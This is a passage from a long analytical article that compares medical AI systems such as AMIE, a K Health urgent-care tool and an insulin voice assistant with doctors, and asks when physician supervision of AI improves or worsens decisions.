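Text chat probably put the doctors at a disadvantage. Doctors are used to speaking with patients, and these doctors had only two practice sessions with the chat window. They could not hear a patient's voice or see a patient wince. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which Tu and colleagues think may have made it seem to have spent more time on the patient. Few people could type that much in 20 minutes. The researchers warn against treating the study as representative of usual practice, even in telemedicine.

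This handicap would affect the ratings for thoroughness and empathy more than the diagnoses. The doctors wrote their lists of diagnoses after the chat, with the transcript in front of them. They still put the correct diagnosis first in 66% of cases, against 78% for AMIE, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine* that compares such studies. Unfamiliarity with chat doesn't explain that gap well, because AMIE did better from the same conversations.

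The specialists were not supposed to know whose work they were grading, but AMIE's style was so different from the doctors' that some may have guessed. Szolovits also noted that the researchers missed the chance to ask the actors whether they thought they had been talking to a doctor or an AI.

The actors probably made history-taking easier than it is in a clinic. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that actors may describe symptoms with more structure and detail than real patients do. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient had poor English.

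The same reviewer's main objection was that almost every scripted patient was ill. The reviewer estimated that well over 80% of primary care doctors' work on new symptoms is ruling disease out. Only ten of the 159 scripts mainly described patients with no worrying new condition. AMIE seemed to keep its lead on those ten, but ten cases are too few to show whether it would frighten healthy people with diagnoses they don't have.

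Google has since relaxed some of these limits. In a 2026 study that the *Nature Medicine* comment lists, AMIE could also use skin photographs, ECGs and medical documents. Its first three diagnoses included the correct one 80% of the time, compared with 68% for doctors.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of AMIE that takes the history and drafts the notes but leaves medical advice to a doctor. In 60 scripted cases it did better at this than clinicians working under the same restriction, though the researchers think their setup probably underestimated the clinicians. This division of labor makes sense if AI takes histories about as well as doctors do, because it saves them time.

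### Where 90% against 37% comes from

epocrates describes these figures as the share of cases in which AMIE and the doctors prescribed appropriate treatment, but nobody prescribed anything in the experiment. After each chat, AMIE and the doctor filled in a questionnaire about possible diagnoses, tests, treatments, follow-up and whether someone should see the patient in person. The specialists graded these answers too, and the two percentages most likely come from their verdicts on the treatments.

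The result counts in AMIE's favor, because the specialists knew the correct diagnosis and had notes on good management. But the 53-point gap is hard to take at face value. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), a later Google study of a newer AMIE, explains that earlier versions might have offered advice as broad as "prescribe an antibiotic". A specialist could fairly call that advice appropriate even though it is too vague to fill as a prescription.

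Their experiment also included a new group of doctors, who could consult clinical guidelines. Specialists rated those doctors' treatments as appropriate in 62% to 71% of cases. The cases and the questions to the specialists were different, but the increase from 37% suggests that much of the doctors' low score in the earlier experiment was due to how Google ran it.

The anonymous reviewer was also concerned that the specialists grading the consultations may prefer active treatment where a family doctor would sensibly wait a week, because specialists mostly see patients who turn out to be ill. That could have lowered the doctors' scores. AMIE did significantly better on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures. The two exceptions were advice on whether to have the patient seen in person and avoiding made-up facts.

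Newer models have also beaten doctors by wide margins on written cases. The *Nature Medicine* comment reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 89% for its reasoning about what to do next, while doctors scored 34%. GPT-4 had scored 43.7% in an earlier trial.

A model with a high average score can still make serious mistakes. The comment also cites a test of 31 LLMs on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The models gave advice that could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. A model's results on other medical tests predicted its safety only moderately well. The comment gives no comparable figure for doctors, who also sometimes give harmful advice.

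### Real visits at Cedars-Sinai

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied real patients at a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai. In the clinic's app, an AI asks the patient about 25 questions in five minutes. It combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the possible diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. Every patient then has a video visit with a doctor, who makes the decisions.

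The doctors could see the AI's suggestions only by scrolling down, and nobody recorded how often they did. The system, made by the company K Health, combines machine-learning models trained on patient records with rules based on guidelines and medical knowledge.

Four experienced physicians graded the AI's suggestions and the doctors' final decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. "Optimal" meant an appropriate diagnosis and treatment that followed guidelines. The AI's suggestions were optimal in 77.1% of 461 visits and the doctors' decisions in 67.1%. The two got the same grade in 67.9% of visits, while the AI did better in 20.8% and the doctor in 11.3%. The graders rated 2.8% of the AI's suggestions and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance.

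The AI's lead came mostly from visits for urinary symptoms, where its grade was higher than the doctor's in 40.8% of cases and lower in 9.2%. For coughs, sore throats and other respiratory symptoms, it was higher in 15.9% and lower in 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms it was higher and lower equally often. Urinary complaints made up only about a fifth of the visits, but by these figures they account for roughly two thirds of the AI's net advantage.

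Graders most often rated the AI higher because the doctor had left out a useful test or treated the patient without one, for example by not sending a urine sample to the laboratory when a patient kept getting infections. Doctors also prescribed antibiotics for viral infections and did not refer some patients for in-person care. Graders often rated the doctor higher because the AI had recommended the emergency room for a healthy young person, or because the patient's story changed between the chat and the video visit. Doctors could also see things, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye, that the AI had misjudged from the patient's answers.

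The study doesn't support the suggestion in Physicians Practice that gaps like this one would mean fewer repeat visits and less unnecessary testing. The AI's most common advantage was recommending tests that doctors had skipped, and Zeltzer and colleagues did not follow the patients, so they don't know who came back.

### The cases the AI left out

The researchers limited the study to respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms because earlier work had shown that the AI was accurate on them. They also excluded 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about one in five, because the AI gave no full recommendation. This happens when the AI estimates a mid-range chance that a patient needs emergency care, in which case it tells the doctor only to consider sending the patient there.

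In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a generally friendly critique, the hospital physician Shahriar lists this among the study's main limitations. Recognizing when to hand a patient over is a strength in any medical system, but it also means that the AI's 77.1% excludes the visits where its confidence was lowest, while the doctors could not exclude the visits they found difficult. The study supports letting such a system handle simple complaints when its confidence is high. It provides no evidence that the AI could run the clinic without doctors, because a doctor would still have to see the fifth of patients who may be the sickest.

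The grading is the weakest part of the study. The graders knew which plan came from the AI because the AI's and the doctor's plans looked different on the page. K Health paid for the research, and its employees took part in the grading. The right answer was also often unclear. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the doctor disagreed, the first two graders differed so much that they needed a third. Shahriar complains that the paper doesn't say what they disagreed about or which side gained from the discussion.

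A fairly small bias could have produced the AI's entire lead. The AI was judged better in about 96 visits and the doctor in about 52. If a preference for the AI had switched 22 verdicts from the doctor to the AI, the true result would be a tie, at about 74 visits each.

However, some conditions were unfavorable to the AI. It made its suggestions before the video visit, without the information patients gave the doctor during it. The doctors could also see those suggestions, and any who followed good advice from them would have narrowed the gap.

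### The insulin trial

The figure of 15 days against more than 56 comes from *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), which reports a small trial at Stanford. The 32 participants were adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or change a daily dose of long-acting insulin. Half received usual care, and the other half got an Amazon smart speaker with an app that adjusted their dose at home. Each patient was in the trial for eight weeks.

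The patient's own clinician first chose a protocol, which set the starting dose, the target range for blood sugar before breakfast and the rules for changing the dose. Each day, the patient told the speaker their latest blood sugar reading and how much insulin they had taken. The AI handled only this two-minute conversation. The app worked out the next dose by applying the protocol's rules, so the same numbers would always give the same dose. Nayak and colleagues write that the technology "was not designed to let the AI independently decide the dose titration", meaning the step-by-step adjustment.

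At eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients in the app group had their blood sugar under control, compared with four of the 16 in usual care. Average blood sugar before breakfast fell by 46 mg/dL in the app group and rose by 23 mg/dL in the usual-care group. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. With so few patients, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

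The improvement came from more frequent dose changes. The app made an average of 7.3 in eight weeks, while patients in usual care had 1.6 because they had to wait for an appointment. Patients with the app also took their insulin more reliably. The trial therefore shows that applying a good rule every day works better than seeing a doctor once or twice in two months. It doesn't show that AI judges insulin doses better than doctors, since doctors had approved the rule. Some health systems already have nurses or pharmacists apply such rules between visits, and the trial did not compare the app with them.

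Another trial tested an insulin calculator for type 1 diabetes that adapted its advice to each patient's past cases. In 33 patients, it controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary calculator, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials. Patients accepted 78.7% of its suggestions for mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% from the ordinary one, so distrust may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, of these two small trials, only the one that applied fixed rules daily found a benefit, and it was large.

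The insulin trial gives the JAMA article some support, because the app changed doses without anyone checking each change and the patients came to no serious harm. That supports automating a routine decision once a clinician has set the limits, an arrangement that many supporters of AI-aided physicians would accept.

### AMIE over three visits

The 2026 study by Liévin and colleagues is a better test of whether an LLM can manage an illness over time. Actors played 100 scripted patients, each of whom had three text chats with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care doctors. Between chats, the script added new test results and the patient's response to treatment.

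In the newer AMIE, one part talks to the patient and a second finds relevant guidelines, reads them in full, analyzes the case and writes a plan that cites the guideline behind each item. The doctors could search the same collection of guidelines. Specialists graded AMIE's plan and the doctor's after every visit.

| Share of cases in which specialists approved | First visit: AMIE / doctors | Second visit: AMIE / doctors | Third visit: AMIE / doctors |
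|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

AMIE's treatments also followed guidelines more often than the doctors' did, in 93% of cases compared with 75% on the second visit, and 97% compared with 79% on the third. The paper gives 91% and 87% for the first visit, but this must be a misprint, because a four-point difference among 100 cases cannot be as statistically significant as the paper reports. About half the comparisons by specialists and actors were ties, and in the rest they usually preferred AMIE.

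The gap in precision probably exaggerates the difference in real care. A precise plan names the drug, the dose and how long to take it. A doctor writing a plan for an imaginary patient may put only "start a statin", but a real prescription has to include those details. The gap of more than 20 points in whether the treatments were appropriate is harder to explain this way, though vague answers may have lowered that score too.

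The design also suited AMIE because the researchers wrote the cases to reflect UK guidelines, gave AMIE software for finding and citing guidelines, and scored the plans partly on how well they matched guidelines. This is a fair test for the many real patients who fit one guideline. It is less informative about a patient with heart failure, kidney disease and arthritis, because the guidelines for those conditions may recommend drugs that interfere with one another.

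The patients' progress also came from a script. If the script had a patient improving by the second visit, a poor choice of drug at the first could not change that. Three scripted visits can test whether AMIE keeps track of a case and revises its plan, but not whether its patients would stay healthier.

Liévin and colleagues also gave AMIE and doctors 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, based on US and UK drug references. Even when AMIE could look things up, it got only 57.9% of the harder questions right, compared with 47.8% for the doctors. On the easier ones it scored 73.8% and they scored 67.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. An error rate above 40% on the harder questions is a poor basis for letting AMIE prescribe unchecked, though the doctors who would check it make such errors too.

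### High blood lipids, osteoarthritis and breast cancer

The JAMA article covers four chronic diseases, but Medical Economics describes a study only for diabetes, and epocrates mentions chronic disease without giving any results. Neither summary identifies the research behind the claims about the other three diseases or makes clear whether it involved patients, written cases or exam questions, so those claims add little to the case for AI.

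The diseases need different kinds of evidence. Treating high blood lipids is a promising job for software because much of it is estimating a patient's risk, choosing a drug and checking a blood test a few months later. A study could measure the change in cholesterol directly. In osteoarthritis, the aim is less pain and better movement, which only the patient can report. For breast cancer, many of the major decisions are about the first course of treatment, so a study of those decisions would provide little evidence about managing a chronic disease. An AI that did well at one of these tasks might not be able to do the others.

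### Following guidelines and getting better

The JAMA article counts treatment as good if it follows guidelines, regardless of what happens to the patient. The four main studies differ in how close they came to measuring patients' health.

| Study | AI system | Patients | What the researchers measured | Evidence about patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, single consultations | LLM | Actors | Diagnoses, and ratings by specialists and actors | None |
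| AMIE, three visits | Newer LLM with guidelines | Actors | Specialists' ratings, partly for agreement with guidelines | None |
| Cedars-Sinai | Machine-learning models and rules | Real | Agreement with guidelines, judged in context | None, because nobody followed the patients |
| Insulin trial | Voice assistant with fixed rules | Real | Days to reach the blood sugar target | Blood sugar and side effects over eight weeks |

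Agreement with guidelines is a reasonable measure when nothing better is available. Good guidelines draw on trials that followed patients, and many of the Cedars-Sinai doctors' departures from guidelines were plain mistakes, such as prescribing an antibiotic for a virus, which doesn't help the patient. The graders there also considered patients' circumstances, such as travel plans.

But a plan that follows the guidelines more closely won't always make the patient healthier. For example, a woman might contact the Cedars-Sinai clinic with her third bladder infection in a year. By the graders' standard, the optimal plan is to test her urine to identify the bacteria instead of guessing at the treatment, and a doctor who orders no tests gives inadequate care.

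Suppose 100 such women contact the clinic, the usual antibiotic would cure 85 of them, and the laboratory takes two days. If the AI always waits for the test and the doctor always prescribes at once, the AI gets 100 optimal grades and the doctor gets none. Yet 85 of the women would get the right drug two days sooner from the doctor. The other 15 would take a drug that doesn't work, and one or two might get a kidney infection that the test could have prevented.

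The better plan for these women depends on whether two more days of pain are worse than a small risk of something serious. The guideline may still be right, partly because careful antibiotic use slows the spread of resistant bacteria, which protects other people. But a score of 100 to 0 greatly exaggerates the difference in the women's own health. Most of the AI's lead at Cedars-Sinai came from urinary complaints, and phoning each patient a week later would have shown how much of that lead the patients noticed.

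## Does a supervising doctor improve or worsen the AI's decisions?

A supervising doctor can improve or worsen the AI's decisions, depending on how accurate the AI is, how well the doctor spots its mistakes and how the two divide the work. In experiments across many fields, people with the final say tend to worsen the results of an AI that performs better than they do. There is less evidence from medicine, and the best-known medical trial, in which GPT-4 scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%, did not test supervision in the usual sense.

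### How good a supervisor has to be

A supervising doctor improves on the AI's decisions only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), according to the break-even formula. Here *p* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of the AI's mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *f* is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the doctor changes to wrong ones.

The table applies this to three AIs of different accuracy. All three have the same supervisor, who corrects half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its correct decisions, a ratio of 10.

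| AI alone | Ratio *c*/*f* needed to improve on it | AI with this doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 77% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 95% |

The first AI is as accurate as o3 was on the CPC cases, the second is about as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 was at diagnosis in KlinikeBench, and the third is Emanuel's hypothetical AI. The doctor greatly improves the first AI's decisions, makes almost no difference to the second's, and makes the third's noticeably worse.

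If this doctor keeps rejecting one correct decision in 20 however good the AI becomes, Emanuel is right that supervision becomes more harmful as AI improves. But doctors who learned that nearly all their corrections were wrong would probably make fewer of them. A doctor who rejected only one correct decision in 10,000 would lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and one who approved everything would not lower it. Supervising an AI that good could easily waste money without endangering patients much.

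AI systems tested on diagnosis and treatment mostly score between 60% and 90%. At those scores, the doctor needs a ratio between 1.5 and 9, which a careful doctor might well achieve.

The doctor's own accuracy does not appear in the formula. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI when working alone can still improve its decisions by recognizing cases the AI gets wrong, or by having information about the patient that the AI lacks. The JAMA article's rule that AI alone beats doctors with AI once the AI is consistently better than doctors is therefore not mathematically necessary, and only experiments can show whether it holds.

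### The 106 experiments

Most of the evidence for the rule comes from a meta-analysis by MIT researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that other teams published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI did the same task.

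They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of participants' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54, but when the people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the result for cases where the AI was better.

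In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

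The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so people had to meet the same condition in each to improve on it. The share of its mistakes they corrected had to be more than about 2.7 times the share of its right answers they spoiled. People reached 90% accuracy on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes there. They didn't meet the condition on the hotel reviews, probably because most people don't know how to recognize a fake one.

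The meta-analysis is good evidence that a human check can backfire. It is weaker evidence about doctors, for several reasons.

Only about a fifth of the 106 experiments (at least 20) were in medicine, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare results by field of work. Their average therefore combines doctors reading scans with paid online participants judging hotel reviews. The average loss was the same for experts and non-experts, at 0.23.

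The results also varied widely. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the people alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%. When people had to choose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 on average. When they had to produce something open-ended, such as a text, it did better by 0.19, although there were too few of these comparisons to rule out chance. Diagnosis seems closer to choosing between fixed options, while a treatment plan involves some of both.

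The losses came mainly from older and simpler AI. The loss was 0.59 with simple statistical models but only 0.02 with deep learning, the technology behind today's AI. It was 0.56 in experiments published in 2020 and 0.47 in those published in 2021, and was gone by 2022. Emanuel and his co-authors set aside the meta-analysis of 83 diagnosis studies because most of its models were out of date, but almost all the AI in the 106 experiments was even older.

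A newer analysis largely answers this objection. Two months after the JAMA article appeared, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They found 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how well the AI did by itself. It fell to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers.

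AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and its human authors checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different company, found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30. The bigger limitation is that the new analysis, like the old one, combines very different jobs.

Both analyses are also slightly biased against the combination, because they compare it with whichever of the two did better alone, and the higher of two imprecise scores is usually a little too high.

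### The 52 clinical studies

The second review in the JAMA article covers only medicine. In that review, according to Medical Economics, doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone, or whichever did better alone, the doctors or the AI.

This finding is too weak to support the JAMA article's argument. If teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone, removing the doctor might save a hospital money but wouldn't make patients safer. Showing that supervision makes care worse would require evidence that teams did worse than AI alone, as they did in the 106 experiments when the AI was better than the people.

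*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes the same review more favorably. By this account, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and clinicians and AI together sometimes did better than either alone, though less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's answer alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. The review therefore gives some support both for redesigning supervision and for dropping it.

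*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits for teams of clinicians and AI, particularly in interpreting scans and other diagnostic material. Many such studies compare the team only with clinicians without AI, which is an easier standard to beat. They also mostly measure performance on a short task rather than patient outcomes.

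### Two trials of doctors using GPT-4

The best-known result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American doctors, about half still in training, had an hour to work through up to six case descriptions based on real patients. All could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely one, and up to three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

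The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also gave each case directly to GPT-4 three times, and its median score was 92%.

The doctors never saw the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%, so the trial doesn't show that they lowered its score to 76%. They had a chat window and chose what to type into it, whereas the researchers wrote and refined a detailed prompt before running GPT-4 alone. A supervising doctor would start from the finished 92% answer and would have to spoil much of it to score 76%. The trial shows that giving doctors a chatbot without training them to use it does little for their diagnoses, which is a warning to the many hospitals that have done this.

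The scoring may also have widened the gap. A blank entry earned nothing and a wrong diagnosis lost no points, so thorough answers had an advantage over brief ones, and fatigue doesn't shorten GPT-4's answers. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of giving a better answer, though this too could be chance. With only six cases, GPT-4's 16-point lead over the doctors with ordinary references is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 30 points.

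Goh and colleagues caution against taking the trial as support for letting an LLM diagnose without a doctor's oversight. Doctors had selected and summarized the facts in the vignettes, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4 could gather them.

The same group's second trial tested decisions about what to do next. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used five vignettes with no one right answer. For example, when a scan happens to show a two-centimeter lump in the lung, the best plan might be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans for one who has little time left.

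This time 92 doctors took part, and those with GPT-4 also had some basic instruction in using it. Doctors with ordinary references scored 35.7%, doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. (These low percentages do not mean that the doctors failed. The graders gave points for every reasonable idea on a very long list.)

Here, doctors using GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. The gap was less than one point, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. The JAMA article's rule is hard to test on this result because GPT-4's lead over unaided doctors also fell just short of statistical significance.

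Goh and colleagues point out that wrong answers lost no points, so the doctors with GPT-4 may have scored higher partly by writing more. Those doctors also took about two minutes longer per case than the doctors without it. The researchers suspect that consulting GPT-4 made the doctors stop and think about the patient's circumstances.

GPT-4 helped with management but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the task, the available information, the scoring and the interaction with GPT-4 as possible reasons. The trials differed in all of these, so they cannot show which one mattered. A management plan may be easier to improve with help because a doctor can add a good suggestion without giving anything up, while accepting someone else's diagnosis usually means abandoning one's own.

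### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

The JAMA article attributes the losses mainly to algorithm aversion. An averse doctor has a high *f* in the formula, but a doctor who often overrules the AI will also overrule more of its mistakes, which raises *c*.

The opposite of rejecting good advice is **over-reliance**, or automation bias, which means accepting a computer's advice when it is wrong. It lowers *c*, but it also lowers *f*, because a doctor who accepts all the advice never spoils a right answer. Neither habit alone determines whether supervision helps. A good supervisor has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and both overly suspicious and overly trusting doctors can be bad at this.

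An experiment with 27 radiologists lets us estimate both quantities. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the experiment. The radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which they believed was from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the test were wrong.

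| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong (*c*) | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two, assuming that 28 of 40 suggestions were right, which makes the pretend AI 70% accurate. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, by about one percentage point. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and these radiologists had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have been 79%.

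The experiment supports both sides of the dispute. As Emanuel would expect, the radiologists turned about a fifth of the AI's correct suggestions into wrong answers. The inexperienced ones also missed four fifths of its wrong suggestions, so they were of little use as a safeguard. Experienced radiologists caught far more of the wrong suggestions but spoiled almost as many of the correct ones.

The exact figures may not hold in a hospital, because the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, much more often than those in clinical use, and the readings affected no patients. Radiologists also disagree about these ratings in ordinary practice, so some of the "spoiled" ones may have been defensible.

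Doctors also follow bad advice when they think it comes from a person. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, they did about equally badly whether they thought the same wrong advice came from a computer or a human expert.

Warning doctors about the problem may not prevent it. In a randomized trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult an LLM about six vignettes. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the LLM's suggestions on three vignettes, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

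### Losing the skill to supervise

The third mechanism, **deskilling**, is the loss of ability through lack of practice. The evidence comes from four colonoscopy centers in Poland that introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Working without the AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centers introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

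A fall of six percentage points in such a short time is worrying because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial, so differences in the patients or the season may have contributed. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, though nobody knows whether it lasts.

The study also measured how well doctors find adenomas on their own, which is a related but different skill from catching an AI's mistakes. A doctor who has stopped scanning the whole screen might still be good at dismissing false alarms.

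If deskilling turns out to be common, hospitals could conclude that doctors make poor supervisors and remove them, or they could have doctors do part of their work without AI to stay in practice, as airlines do with pilots. Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well doctors perform unassisted. For now, colonoscopy patients are better off with the AI switched on. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share found to have at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

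### What chess can and cannot show

The JAMA article uses chess to illustrate how human oversight could stop improving an AI's decisions. For years, the best teams of people and computers beat computers alone, but they no longer do. The formula suggests that this happened because, as chess programs made fewer bad moves, human partners had to be right in a growing share of disagreements to improve the team's play, and eventually none were good enough.

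The same could happen in medicine, but unlike a human chess partner, who sees the same board as the computer, a doctor often has information that the AI lacks. This is most of what makes supervising a medical AI worthwhile. At Cedars-Sinai, only the doctors could see the patients on video. This advantage will shrink as AI gets direct access to cameras, scans and records, though a patient may still tell a doctor something that never reaches the record.

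The result of a chess game is also known within hours, and a program can play millions of games against itself. In medicine the result may take years to appear, and it is often unclear whether the treatment caused it. Medical AI may therefore take longer to become so reliable that no doctor can improve on its decisions. Unlike chess, medicine also has no single measure of success, because patients can reasonably disagree about what a good result would be.

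People draw different conclusions from the comparison with chess. KevinMD's *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025) treats superior machines as inevitable but argues that doctors must sign off on every treatment.

### Teams that beat both

Some teams of a person and an AI do better than the AI alone, even when the AI is the better of the two. Only three of the 106 experiments in the first meta-analysis divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and in two of those three the team did better than either alone.

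In one study, an AI sorted images and predicted how confident a person would be about each. It kept the images on which it was more confident than it expected the person to be, and passed the rest to the person. In the other, physical therapists checked the AI's analysis of a patient and corrected particular details before the AI made the assessment. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the human has the final say.

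The table compares these two experiments with the others that measured people alone, AI alone, and people and AI together. The fifth row is from McDuff and colleagues' test of internists with Google's model.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Person decides after seeing the AI's answer |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Person decides after seeing the AI's answer |
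| Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% | Doctor asks GPT-4 what they like |
| Management reasoning | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% | Doctor asks GPT-4 what they like |
| Listing the right diagnosis in the first ten | 44.4% | 59.1% | 51.7% | Doctor asks Google's model what they like |
| Sorting images | 67% | 75% | 84% | AI passes some images to a person |
| Assessing physical therapy patients | 75% | 87% | 93% | Therapist corrects details, AI decides |

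The last two rows contradict the JAMA article's rule, because the AI was clearly better than the people, and people and AI together were better still. These are only two small experiments, and in the third experiment of this kind, which involved writing summaries, people did best alone. But the 2026 analysis of generative AI also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such experiments may differ in other ways too.

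Another approach is to combine independent opinions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 vignettes, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat groups of either kind alone. People and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This is closer to a vote than to supervision, and the best results needed several people and several AI systems. A hospital could arrange that for a difficult case, but it would hardly be practical for a routine one such as a sore throat.

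*Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes research in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which AI models diagnosed complex cases better when doctors contributed their own ideas, though the number of cases was small.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from the same 106 experiments and emphasizes that people need a chance to learn how to work with the AI. That makes sense, because people can't know when to trust a system without finding out how often it was right. In many clinics, a doctor who overrules an AI never learns whether that was the correct decision.

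Doctors working with AI have had their largest success in breast cancer screening. A Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers discovered between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, so the increase in detection did not come with more missed cancers.

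The trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists were still needed. The JAMA article already makes an exception for radiology. Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit a team of doctor and AI because the doctor can quickly check a spot the AI marks on a scan, whereas checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making the diagnosis.

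### A doctor as the safeguard

Regulators mostly expect a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review an AI's output before anyone acts on it. The article calls this a flawed solution because it assumes that busy doctors can care for patients and reliably detect a complex system's errors at the same time.

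Its example is a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while the AI marks it as highly suspicious. If the doctor goes along with the AI, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, they have to document and justify the decision, reassure the patient, and risk being blamed if the lump turns out to be cancer. Accepting the AI's answer is less trouble, even for a doctor who is fairly sure it is wrong.

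This argument leads to a different remedy from the JAMA article's, although it is sometimes taken as support for the article because, according to both, having a doctor supervise the AI doesn't work. Toro-Tobon objects that this supervision shifts responsibility for safety from the companies that build AI to the doctors who use it. If doctors can't be relied on to catch the AI's errors, those errors matter more, and the case for testing the AI thoroughly before anyone uses it is stronger.

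A single doctor cannot see some of an AI's failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false. Doctors who saw one alarm at a time could not have worked out these error rates, but they could ignore a false alarm. An autonomous system acting on the same alarms would have treated many people who did not have sepsis.

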